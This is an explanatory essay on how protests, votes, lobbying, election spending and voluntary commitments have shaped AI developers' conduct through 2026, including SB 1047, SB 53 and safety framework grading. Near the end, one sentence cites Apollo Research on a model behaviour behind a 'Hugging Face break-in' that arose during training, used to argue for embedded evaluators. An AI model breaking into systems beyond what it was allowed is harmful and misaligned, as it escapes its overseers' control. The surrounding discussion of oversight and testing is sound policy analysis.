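People who protest against AI development itself have made larger demands, with less success. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office that lasted about a month, demanding that the company stop racing to build more powerful AI. Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet held a shorter hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London. Trazzi's demand was narrower. He wanted Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, to say that the company would stop developing frontier models if the other major developers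 did the same.

Neither company agreed. In January 2026, when an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every other company and country joined, he answered, "I think so." That was close to what Trazzi had requested, but it came four months later and in reply to a journalist. The hunger strike may have helped bring the question into public discussion, but it did not produce a commitment.

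Trazzi then organised a march in San Francisco on 21 March 2026. Around 200 people walked between the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI and asked each chief executive to promise to pause if the others did too. None made the promise in response. Some AI leaders called for a slower pace that September, but by then more than a thousand of the industry's employees had signed a letter about it, so it is hard to give the march much of the credit.

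PauseAI, a campaign group that began in the Netherlands in 2023, wants an international agreement to halt the training of the most powerful models until developers can make them safe. It has also made smaller demands. In June 2025 its supporters protested outside Google DeepMind because the safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro had been late, and it organised the letter of complaint that 60 British legislators signed. Google had already published a fuller report in April. The campaign got attention in Parliament, but it did not achieve anything close to a pause.

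### Polls and votes

Large majorities say in polls that they want AI rules. Gallup found in spring 2025 that 80% of American adults favoured rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. In a poll that autumn by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, 64% said that nobody should build superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or that nobody should ever build it. But respondents give up nothing by agreeing, and such polls do not show whether they would vote against a candidate who disagreed.

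Data centres provide a better test, because people have voted on them directly. A poll cited in TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* found majority opposition, and the November 2026 elections went the same way. Voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to CNBC, and Bloomberg found only one town that voted in favour of data centres (both quoted in Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) counts 13 states. In Ohio, ten cities and villages amended their charters to restrict large data centres, some with more than 70% of the vote.

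It is harder to show that views on data centres decide elections. The strongest example is Georgia's Public Service Commission, which regulates electricity companies. After an argument over data centres and household bills, Democrats won two of its five seats in 2025 and a third in 2026, which gave them control for the first time since 1996. But 2026 was a good year for Democrats in many places, and Ruddock cautions that one issue rarely decides a statewide race. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) found "limited evidence" that views on data centres consistently determine results.

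Politicians may act because they fear losing votes, even if that fear is unfounded. Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, ordered a pause on connecting data centres to the grid three months before he stood for re-election. The incoming governors of Georgia and Maine, both Democrats, also want to pause construction.

Local opposition to data centres is mostly about bills, pollution and local control. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, connects the results to years of work by Black environmental organisers. A voter who rejects a data centre because of electricity prices may have no opinion on how OpenAI tests its models. AI safety campaigners who count every such vote as support could easily overestimate how many people would join them.

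### Why users win on features and lose on development policy

Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, compared 43 disputes in which identifiable people had made specific demands of an identifiable organisation that builds or uses AI. They selected these from 87 candidates found in the news, in two earlier academic studies and in the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of AI failures. They stopped adding cases when further ones revealed no new patterns. Three researchers then coded who had objected, to what, how the organisation responded and what followed.

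The disputes studied had four kinds of result: a remedy for individuals, a change to the AI system, a change to wider policy or practice, and little or no change. Four disputes ended within the year they began, including one over the algorithm that set British students' A-level grades in 2020 and one over a chatbot that gave harmful advice to people with eating disorders. In all four, the harm was immediate, people knew who had caused it, and the organisation had an easy alternative. Britain, for example, could go back to grades from teachers.

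Demands stalled when the harm was in the future and conceding would have hurt an organisation's main interests. The researchers include in this group the 2023 open letter asking developers to pause training and the protests by Google employees against Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government whose terms prevented Google from withdrawing its services. Strong coalitions and wide publicity did not overcome these obstacles.

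The study is a good guide to how disputes develop, but it can't provide a success rate. It covers well-documented cases selected for variety, so it misses quiet failures, and many of the targets were government agencies. Its account of what helps a campaign still fits the cost model and explains the GPT-4o and Fable reversals. In both reversals, the company could meet the demand in a day, users could see at once whether it had, and no competitor gained an advantage.

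Another reason customers are badly placed to demand slower development is that most of them want better models, so the market rewards developers for moving faster. A customer who leaves ChatGPT over safety will probably switch to Claude or Gemini, and their money then pays for another company's frontier training.

Product complaints can also work against safety. The users whose complaints brought back GPT-4o were defending a model that others considered too eager to please. A company that always gave users what they wanted would sometimes remove safeguards that protected them or others.

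### Whether disruption hurts moderate campaigners

Disruptive protest attracts attention but can make people dislike the protesters. Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) tested this in a series of experiments on protests from across the political spectrum. When activists blocked traffic or damaged property, people considered them less moral, identified with them less and were less likely to support their cause.

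Radical tactics by one faction may still increase support for a more moderate faction of the same movement. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) found this effect in two online experiments with 2,772 people, who saw the moderates as more reasonable by comparison. A faction with radical demands but ordinary tactics did not have this effect.

Ostarek and colleagues (2024) found something similar outside the laboratory. They surveyed more than 1,400 people in Britain before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, London's orbital motorway, in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. The gain was small, and it was in support for an organisation rather than for a climate policy.

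Violence appears to have a different effect. Omar Wasow's study of the American civil rights era linked nearby nonviolent protests to more votes for the Democrats and violent ones to fewer. AI campaigners face this danger too. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay indoors because of a threat it linked to a man formerly associated with Stop AI, a group known for blocking the company's doors. Stop AI said it was committed to nonviolence, but the incident let people associate a whole movement with one man.

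None of these studies was about AI. They suggest that a sit-in by another protest group is less of a risk to groups such as PauseAI than violence would be, provided the public can already tell the groups apart. Few people can name one AI protest group, so a moderate organisation may not benefit as Friends of the Earth did.

### Telling a passing outcry from lasting pressure

The size of an outcry at its peak is a poor guide to how long it will last. ChatGPT's uninstall figures for 28 February were dramatic, but subscriptions and revenue over the following quarters are better evidence of whether customers stayed away. A short outcry can still be effective. The complaints about Fable's hidden safeguard died down largely because Anthropic had met the main demand.

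Pressure lasts longer when people are regularly reminded of their grievance. A household with a higher electricity bill is reminded every month, whereas someone angry about a news story may soon forget it. Planning hearings, decisions on electricity rates and elections also give opponents a date to prepare for. PauseAI has had no comparable date when a developer must seek permission to train its next model.

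Organised groups matter more than petition signatures because they can keep sending people to hearings. Data Center Watch counted 396 active opposition groups at the end of 2025 and 833 three months later, according to Fortune (2026). They covered 49 states. Support from both parties is another good sign, since a campaign tied to one party can lose its influence at the next election.

Officials may also act before there is anything to protest against. In August 2026 the town council of Harpersville, Alabama, banned new data centres for six months, although nobody had proposed building one there.

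## How companies push back

A company under pressure can spend money to lower its cost of resisting. Suppose a bill would cost a developer $500 million and has a 40% chance of becoming law, for an expected cost of $200 million. A $20 million campaign that lowers the chance to 30% reduces that expected cost by $50 million, so it is worth paying for even though the bill may still pass.

Companies also use methods other than money. In the disputes that Pi and colleagues studied, organisations denied responsibility, played down the harm, restricted who could challenge them, defended the technology, withheld information, or made small and late concessions. In Peculiar, Missouri, for example, a company planning a data centre had elected officials sign non-disclosure agreements that stopped them from telling residents the details. The study relied on public sources, which miss most private lobbying.

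### Lobbying: California's SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047, a safety bill for AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to write safety plans, be able to shut a model down, and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Anthropic supported it only after Wiener had weakened it, partly on the company's advice. KQED's *California Blinks* reports that he removed a provision that would have let the attorney general sue over negligent safety practices before a disaster happened.

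Investors ran the most visible part of the campaign. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* describes a website where Andreessen Horowitz gave Californians a form letter to send to their representatives. Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, organised a letter claiming that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. Wiener called this "categorically false". An early draft of the bill did threaten developers with perjury charges, but for lying to the state. Both firms, which owned stakes in OpenAI, said they were defending small companies.

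A company can also oppose a bill through a trade association without signing anything itself. Transformer found that Apple, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic all either lobbied against SB 1047 or belonged to associations that did. Membership does not prove agreement, so it is useful to ask a company whether it shares its association's position on a particular bill.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. By then 165 companies and organisations had registered their opposition, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*. Their influence on him is harder to establish. OpenAI (2024) had argued in a letter to Wiener that the federal government should regulate frontier models. Newsom (2024) rejected that argument in his veto message, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted".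 He objected instead that the bill covered only the largest models and ignored how people used them. Several members of Congress from his own party had also asked for a veto. Political scientist Thad Kousser suggested to KQED that officials who could not judge the technical claims may have chosen the safer course because so many people in the industry were warning them.

Wiener introduced SB 53, the disclosure law now in force, in 2025. The table compares it with his earlier bill, using the list of dropped provisions in Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* and the analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025).

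| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53 before the final amendments | SB 53 as passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models with an unreasonable risk | Developer may not release them | Developer discloses how it manages risk | Developer discloses how it manages risk |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Independent audits | Every year | From 2030 | None |
| Largest penalty | Up to 10% of computing cost for a first violation | $10 million | $1 million |

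The maximum penalty in SB 53 is $1 million. Under SB 1047, the penalty could have reached $100 million for a model that took $1 billion of computing to train. According to the committee's analysis, legislators narrowed SB 53 "to address opposition concerns". The final version also stops cities and counties from regulating frontier models themselves, and it requires developers to report the theft of a model as a critical incident only if the theft leads to injury or death.

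Wiener's staff told San Francisco Public Press that they were unable to say who had requested the individual changes. This kind of resistance requires little more than lobbyists' time, and almost nobody sees it. The best way to detect it is to compare the drafts from a bill's last few weeks, although they don't show who requested each change.

### Election spending: Leading the Future and its rivals

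Leading the Future, the super PAC network that Greg Brockman helped fund, copied a method that had worked for the cryptocurrency industry. In 2024, the crypto super PAC Fairshake spent heavily against the industry's critics in Congress, which later passed a law the industry wanted. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million push* that one of Leading the Future's two heads was also a spokesman for Fairshake.

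The network told CNBC that it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025 (*What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections*, 2026). That total probably includes pledges and money held by affiliates, because the network's main committee had reported receipts of only $75.8 million by June 2026. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million, and the Brockmans together gave another $25 million. Other donors included Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, and the AI company Perplexity.

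Its main target was Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's co-author, who was running in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. The network spent about $8 million opposing him. Groups that favour AI regulation spent more than $19 million supporting him, according to *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026). About $15 million of that came from Public First, a rival network with significant backing from Anthropic. Bores narrowly lost in June 2026.

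Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, the non-profit part of that network, on condition that the money be spent on public education, not elections. This condition has limited force because a group that receives money for education can spend more of its other money on politics. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Dario Amodei separately gave $1 million of his own money. Seven OpenAI employees gave a total of more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a smaller super PAC.

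Voters may not realise that an advertisement comes from the AI industry. According to *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, a post by one of his supporters, attacks on him by the super PAC network Leading the Future left out AI safety and criticised his past job at Palantir. That criticism is odd because a Palantir co-founder is among the network's donors. Federal filings name a super PAC's donors but may not show who ultimately receives its money. Leading the Future paid more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future, OpenAI-Linked Super PAC Network, Held Back* (2026). A watchdog has complained that this conceals the real contractors. The network says its methods are legal, and the election regulator has too few members in office to rule on the complaint.

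Win rates are a poor measure of what campaign spending achieved. By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries, but a group can improve its record by supporting people who would have won anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn't* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake won all 74 of its 2026 races in which one candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

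### Pre-emption: replacing state laws with a federal one

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state laws, which lawyers call pre-emption. This appeals to developers because one federal law could override many state laws they oppose. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of a large budget bill. OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz had supported the idea, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

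In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. The order repealed no state laws. The privacy group EPIC has opposed each federal attempt to override state AI laws since then, and argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (2026). The White House also pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop an AI transparency bill.

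Congress then considered a compromise. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that it would override state laws for three years. In return, frontier developers would face audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Trahan's revised bill and the two other main proposals in Congress would leave stronger state laws in place, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None of these proposals has passed.

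Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the mix of state laws to survive, though a federal standard may follow. Brad Carson, who leads Public First Action, told CNBC that he would accept pre-emption of state laws as part of a comprehensive federal law, so the disagreement is largely about what would replace the state rules. A bill that cancels those rules immediately but postpones federal duties, or imposes none, mainly protects companies from regulation.

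### Subpoenas to critics

In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas, legal demands for documents, to at least seven non-profit groups that had criticised it. The subpoenas were part of its defence against Musk's lawsuit over its restructuring. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a small group that co-sponsored SB 53, said a sheriff's deputy served him with one at home in August, while the bill was still before the legislature. He said OpenAI wanted his private messages about SB 53 with legislators and former OpenAI employees. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said OpenAI demanded a list of the journalists and congressional offices his group had spoken to about the restructuring.

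OpenAI's Jason Kwon replied that several groups began opposing the restructuring after Musk sued, and that Encode had filed a brief supporting part of his case. OpenAI wanted to know who was funding the groups and whether they were coordinating with Musk. Encode and the Midas Project said Musk was not funding them.

Kwon's explanation makes sense of the questions about Musk's money, but it is much less convincing for the demand for messages about a state bill that was not at issue in the lawsuit. A subpoena like this is best judged by comparing the documents it requests with the legal claims in the case.

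The legal fees were trivial for OpenAI but not for groups with a handful of staff, which had to find lawyers and spend time answering. OpenAI's reputation suffered more than its finances. Joshua Achiam, the company's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

### Project Nimbus: contracts and dismissals

A company can also sign a contract that makes it harder to give in to pressure later. In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, an Israeli cloud contract worth about $1.2 billion. An Israeli finance ministry lawyer told reporters at the time that its terms barred the companies from shutting off services because of a boycott or refusing to serve particular government bodies. The contract is not public. Google has said that its usual acceptable use rules apply and that the work does not involve weapons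 or intelligence services.

If the reports are right, the clause makes it harder for a company to concede, because withdrawing would breach its contract. It also means the company must keep serving the customer even if it comes to regret the deal. Google faced no such obstacle over Project Maven. Microsoft, which was not part of Nimbus, disabled some services for an Israeli military unit in September 2025 after press reports about surveillance of Palestinians. Employees who object to such work would do best to ask about the exit terms before the company signs.

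In April 2024 employees held sit-ins against Nimbus at Google offices in New York and California. Police arrested nine people. Google dismissed 28 employees the next day and more the following week, about 50 in all by the organisers' count. Google said the dismissed employees had disrupted colleagues' work and blocked access to its offices. The organisers said some had only been watching, and complained to the federal labour board. An employer can reasonably stop people from occupying an executive's office, but dismissing bystanders would discourage lawful protest as well. Whether the dismissals were reasonable therefore depends on what each person did. The same question remains unanswered for OpenAI's dismissals in 2026.

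### The companies' case

Some bills deserve opposition. SB 1047's shutdown rule would have been hard to apply to a model that anyone could download, because its developer cannot switch off other people's copies. In R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), a coalition organised by the free-market think tank accepted that the bill's supporters had made amendments in good faith, but still called the bill "fundamentally flawed" because it regulated the development of models. Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024) reported that opponents also warned that compliance costs would hurt start-ups. That argument was weaker because the bill was aimed at models costing more than $100 million, though start-ups that build on those models could have suffered if developers had withheld them.

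Different rules in different states cost developers money, because a developer usually releases the same model across the whole country and has to track every state's definitions and deadlines. The current laws in California, New York and Illinois are similar enough that most of the extra cost is probably paperwork. That cost would rise sharply if one state required something that another prohibited.

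Companies and their executives also have a legal right to take part in politics, and their opponents use the same methods. Public First spent nearly twice as much for Bores as Leading the Future spent against him. Someone who objects only to Leading the Future's spending should have a reason other than the side it took, such as hidden funding or false claims.

### Does resistance backfire?

Bores thinks the spending against him "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Calvin went further in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), saying that Bores was polling in single digits until Leading the Future attacked him, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Both men have an interest in this account, and $19 million of advertising in Bores's favour must also have helped. But Leading the Future spent $8 million on the race, and the winner,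 Micah Lasher, also supports AI regulation. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a halt to data centre construction.

There is little sign that the network's money frightened other politicians, although Bores's campaign said the network wanted to "make an example" of him. Fiefia made the industry's money an issue in his own campaign and won his June race for the Utah Senate.

The networks became more cautious after June. Sledge found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.8 million on one of them, supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that her opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Her defeat is weak evidence of a backlash, because most Republicans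 backed by either AI network lost in a good year for Democrats. Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Leading the Future also endorsed the RAISE Act in 2026, after spending millions against its co-author, Alex Bores. This was partly a retreat, since the network and its sister group had run a $10 million campaign the year before for federal law to override state rules. But Governor Kathy Hochul had persuaded legislators to weaken the act before she signed it, including by cutting the largest fine from $30 million to $3 million. CNBC reports that these changes won Leading the Future's support, while Bores had wanted the stricter version. The sister group endorsed the Illinois audit law only after the legislature had passed it, when opposing it would have achieved little.

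Quiet amendments therefore seem to have served the industry well, unlike public attacks, which seem to have served it badly. But the gains from amendments have not always lasted. California dropped a requirement for independent audits from SB 53 in September 2025, and within a year Illinois had enacted one with OpenAI's support.

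## Getting a commitment that can be checked and does not lapse

A company that gives in to pressure usually writes its own promise, and it can word that promise carefully to take back much of what its critics have won. Critics have the most influence over the wording before they call off their campaign, while the company still wants something from them.

### Four tests for a promise

A commitment is more likely to hold if it passes four tests:

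1. The company can carry it out alone.
2. It names an act and a date.
3. Outsiders can see whether the company did it.
4. Reversing it is costly.

Suppose a developer promises to "work with governments and industry to ensure that powerful AI is safe". If nothing happens, it can blame the governments or the industry. It has not committed to a specific action or date, so nobody could show that it broke the promise.

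Suppose a developer promises that, from 1 March 2027, it will publish a safety report on every new model no later than the day anyone outside the company can use the model. If a report is late, business customers may cancel their contracts and get their money back. The developer can keep this promise without anyone's help, and anyone can check it by comparing the date of the report with the date the model became available. The developer also can't remove the customers' right by editing its website. The reports could still be useless, so critics would also need to settle what they must contain.

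The last two tests fit into the cost model. Suppose keeping a promise costs a company $30 million, and breaking it would cost $60 million if outsiders found out. With a 25% chance of discovery, breaking the promise has an expected cost of $15 million, so the company gains by breaking it. If the chance rises to 60%, the expected cost is $36 million and keeping the promise is cheaper.

The first test is hard to meet for a core demand such as slower training, so developers prefer to say they would pause if everyone else did. That lets each of them wait for the others. A company can still promise its own part without conditions. It could commit to signing a specific agreement within 30 days of three named rivals signing it, and to letting a named outside body decide whether they are complying.

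### How AI companies have scored

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including on outside testing and security. Nine more companies joined later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about their conduct. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half.

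The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. The average score was 17%, and 11 companies got zero. A zero means the researchers found no public evidence of protection. Companies have good reason to keep their defences secret, so one with strong security could still score zero, and the public couldn't tell it from one that had done nothing. A confidential inspection could help the public tell them apart if the inspector published the overall result.

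In the next set of promises, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies agreed to publish safety frameworks before the following summit, held in Paris in February 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists six companies that signed and had still not published one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The deadline made these failures easy to spot, but there was no penalty for missing it.

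Twelve companies did publish frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues at the research group SaferAI graded them using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company states the greatest risk it will accept. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion, and gave firm wording a higher score than phrases such as "we may consider". The four groups of criteria in the table count equally towards the overall score.

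| | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Reducing risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Median of all 12 | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best of all 12 combined | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

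The bottom row shows what a company would score if it copied the best provision any of the 12 companies wrote for each criterion. The benchmark is demanding for a young industry, but a typical company could triple its score just by adopting its competitors' best provisions.

The details of the frameworks make them hard to enforce. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if risks were "material and unjustifiable", which leaves almost every decision to xAI. Meta clearly promised to stop development if its safeguards failed, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. A competitor's equally dangerous model could therefore release Meta from its promise. All 12 companies scored zero on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators report.

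These grades measure what companies wrote, so a company with careful practices and a vague document scores badly. That is largely why OpenAI could score 83% in one study and 33% in the other. The first compared its disclosed conduct with some fairly loose pledges, and the second compared its written rules with those of much older industries. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. And rankings change with the method. AI Lab Watch, which rates a wider range of safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%.

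### Four promises that lapsed or ended in dispute

#### OpenAI's 20% of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team, a safety group that Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever led until they resigned in May 2024. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, to be used over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that the team had never received anything close to that share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power.

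The figure was less precise than it sounded because it was a share of a total that OpenAI did not publish. The share was also based on the total on one day in 2023, so if OpenAI's computing power later grew tenfold, the whole amount would come to only 2% of the new total. The promise had no yearly schedule, so OpenAI could have provided almost nothing in the first year and still claimed to be on track. A stronger promise would have set an amount for each quarter and allowed the team's leaders to say publicly whether they had received it.

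#### Google's late safety report

In 2023 Google told the White House that it would publish reports on significant new public releases. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published its first safety document for the model, which was six pages long, about three weeks later. Google called the March version experimental and said it had honoured its commitments.

In their letter that August, organised by PauseAI, the 60 British legislators asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it. They also asked for a timetable for future reports and the names of any outside testers. Google's distinction has some basis, since an experimental model may change within weeks. But people were already using this one and faced whatever risks the report was meant to describe.

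California's SB 53 now forbids such a delay, but its definition of deployment leaves out access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model, so a company could still try an argument like Google's.

#### Google's pledge on weapons

After the Project Maven protests, Google adopted a list of excluded uses that covered weapons, as well as surveillance that violated international norms. Google deleted the list in February 2025. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments sharing their values should work together on AI that supports national security. Google replaced the list with a promise of appropriate human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

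Google's old pledge was fairly specific, and it lasted more than six years. But Google hadn't made the pledge to any particular party, so it could withdraw it without anyone's consent. Keeping the pledge also became more expensive as armed forces bought more AI and other developers sold it to them. The employees who won the pledge might have protected it better by also asking for a year's public notice of any change, to give later employees time to object.

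#### Anthropic's promise to stop

From 2023, Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm "unless we have implemented safety and security measures" that kept the risk acceptable. The commitment applied whatever its competitors did.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced that promise. According to Time, the new version commits the company to delay development if its leaders believe both that it is ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Anthropic also moved many of the stricter safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry.

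Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Time that it made little sense to bind only Anthropic if its competitors were "blazing ahead". The company also said that its tests often could not show clearly whether a model had become dangerous enough to trigger the next set of safeguards, and that governments had done less than it had hoped when it wrote the first version. It thought no company could defend its models against the most capable state attackers without government help.

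These reasons are serious, particularly the last, because a promise that a company can't carry out alone fails the first test. But Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors, and the promise was valuable mainly because it applied whatever they did. Under the new wording, a developer in second place has no duty to stop, and Anthropic's own leaders judge whether the company is ahead. Stelling and colleagues warn that companies measuring risk against one another could lower their standards together.

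The new policy is easier to check in other ways. Anthropic promised to publish a roadmap of safety goals and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. So it gave up a promise that could have made it fall behind its competitors and added several that are much less burdensome, as the cost model would predict. Chris Painter of METR, the AI testing group, told Time that he welcomed the openness but worried that danger might now grow gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm.

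The announcement came on the day Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic its deadline over military use of Claude. The two limits in that dispute were in Anthropic's contracts, not in the promise it was replacing, so the timing is weaker evidence of a link than it looks.

### Symbolic compliance

Symbolic compliance lets a company keep its promise to the letter without changing anything its critics care about. The sociologist Lauren Edelman described how American employers responded to civil rights laws by creating equal opportunity offices and complaint procedures. These showed courts and the public that the employer was trying, whether or not it hired or promoted different people. Such an office may still be useful, because the people who run it may take its purpose seriously and press for more.

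Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, tested when such commitments lead to real improvement. They studied American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had committed to look for their own violations and report them to the Environmental Protection Agency, which offered lower penalties in return.

Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators were watching them and their competitors closely. Plants with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to do so. Plants were also more likely to keep commitments they had made without an explicit threat of punishment, so promises forced out of companies may be less reliable.

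One explanation is that plants that volunteer already intend to improve. Another is that managers who promise something to end a threat lose interest once the threat has gone. Either way, campaigners who win a pledge through threats should expect to put more effort into checking it. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, which had weak sanctions, is consistent with that conclusion.

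Their results come from factories where inspectors knew what to measure. AI developers face much lighter inspection, so by their reasoning symbolic compliance should be more common in AI. xAI's record is one possible example. Stelling and colleagues report that its draft framework, published for the Paris deadline, contained specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks, without the report on test results it had said it would share. The final framework, published in August, had no such thresholds. xAI had published a framework, as it promised in Seoul, but the final version gave outsiders less to hold it to.

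If a new policy has not delayed a release or led to a new safeguard after a year, perhaps no problem arose, but a company that tests its models seriously would usually have an example of either.

### Contracts, laws and audits

A *contract* gives its parties a right to sue, but campaigners usually aren't among them. One exception came after the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013, killing more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Over 200 clothing brands signed a binding agreement with two international union federations to have their suppliers' factories inspected and repaired. The unions later took two brands to arbitration, and one of the brands agreed to pay $2.3 million towards repairs. An AI developer could sign a similar agreement with a union or a group of large customers, but probably only for a peripheral demand or under very heavy pressure, because the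 agreement would give outsiders a permanent way to take it to court.

Contracts also work only if the parties are willing to enforce them. A customer who depends on a model may overlook a breach, and the two sides can agree to drop a term without telling anyone.

A *statute* binds companies that would never have volunteered, and a company cannot repeal it alone. But when a law enforces a company's own rules, its effect depends on which rules the company puts forward. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53. Stelling and colleagues graded the Responsible Scaling Policy instead because it was more comprehensive. The company rules that the state can enforce are therefore those in the document filed under the law, which may contain less than the developer's best-known promises.

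An *independent audit* helps most with the third test. Homewood and colleagues distinguish compliance reviews, which check whether a company follows its framework, from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework is good enough. A company with a very weak framework could pass a compliance review every year.

They also show how much audits can vary. In the least demanding version, an accounting firm reads the company's policies and organisation charts, and the company announces only that a review has taken place. In the most demanding, accountants and technical experts interview staff and examine the company's systems every year. The company then publishes a summary and delays certain actions until it has fixed the important failures. After either audit, the company could say that an independent reviewer had examined it. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 could resemble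 either version.

Companies have some fair objections to audits. Reviews take up managers' time, and a reviewer's files give thieves another target. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. To reduce this risk, they suggest recording which files reviewers open and showing the most sensitive material only in secure rooms, as other industries do. Employees may also speak less openly in an interview if they think their managers will find out what they said.

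### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works for an outside organisation but spends weeks or months inside a developer, examining models that are still in training. Outside groups used to do most of their testing shortly before a model's release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development. Testing a finished model also can't show whether a company is monitoring all the ways its own staff use it.

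On 12 September 2026, after Anthropic had pledged to admit such evaluators, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give them "employee-like access". Ten days later OpenAI confirmed that it would let outside groups assess models during training, but it named no partner and set no terms for access (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). OpenAI also published seven principles for assessors, which include giving the company time to fix problems before anyone publishes them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

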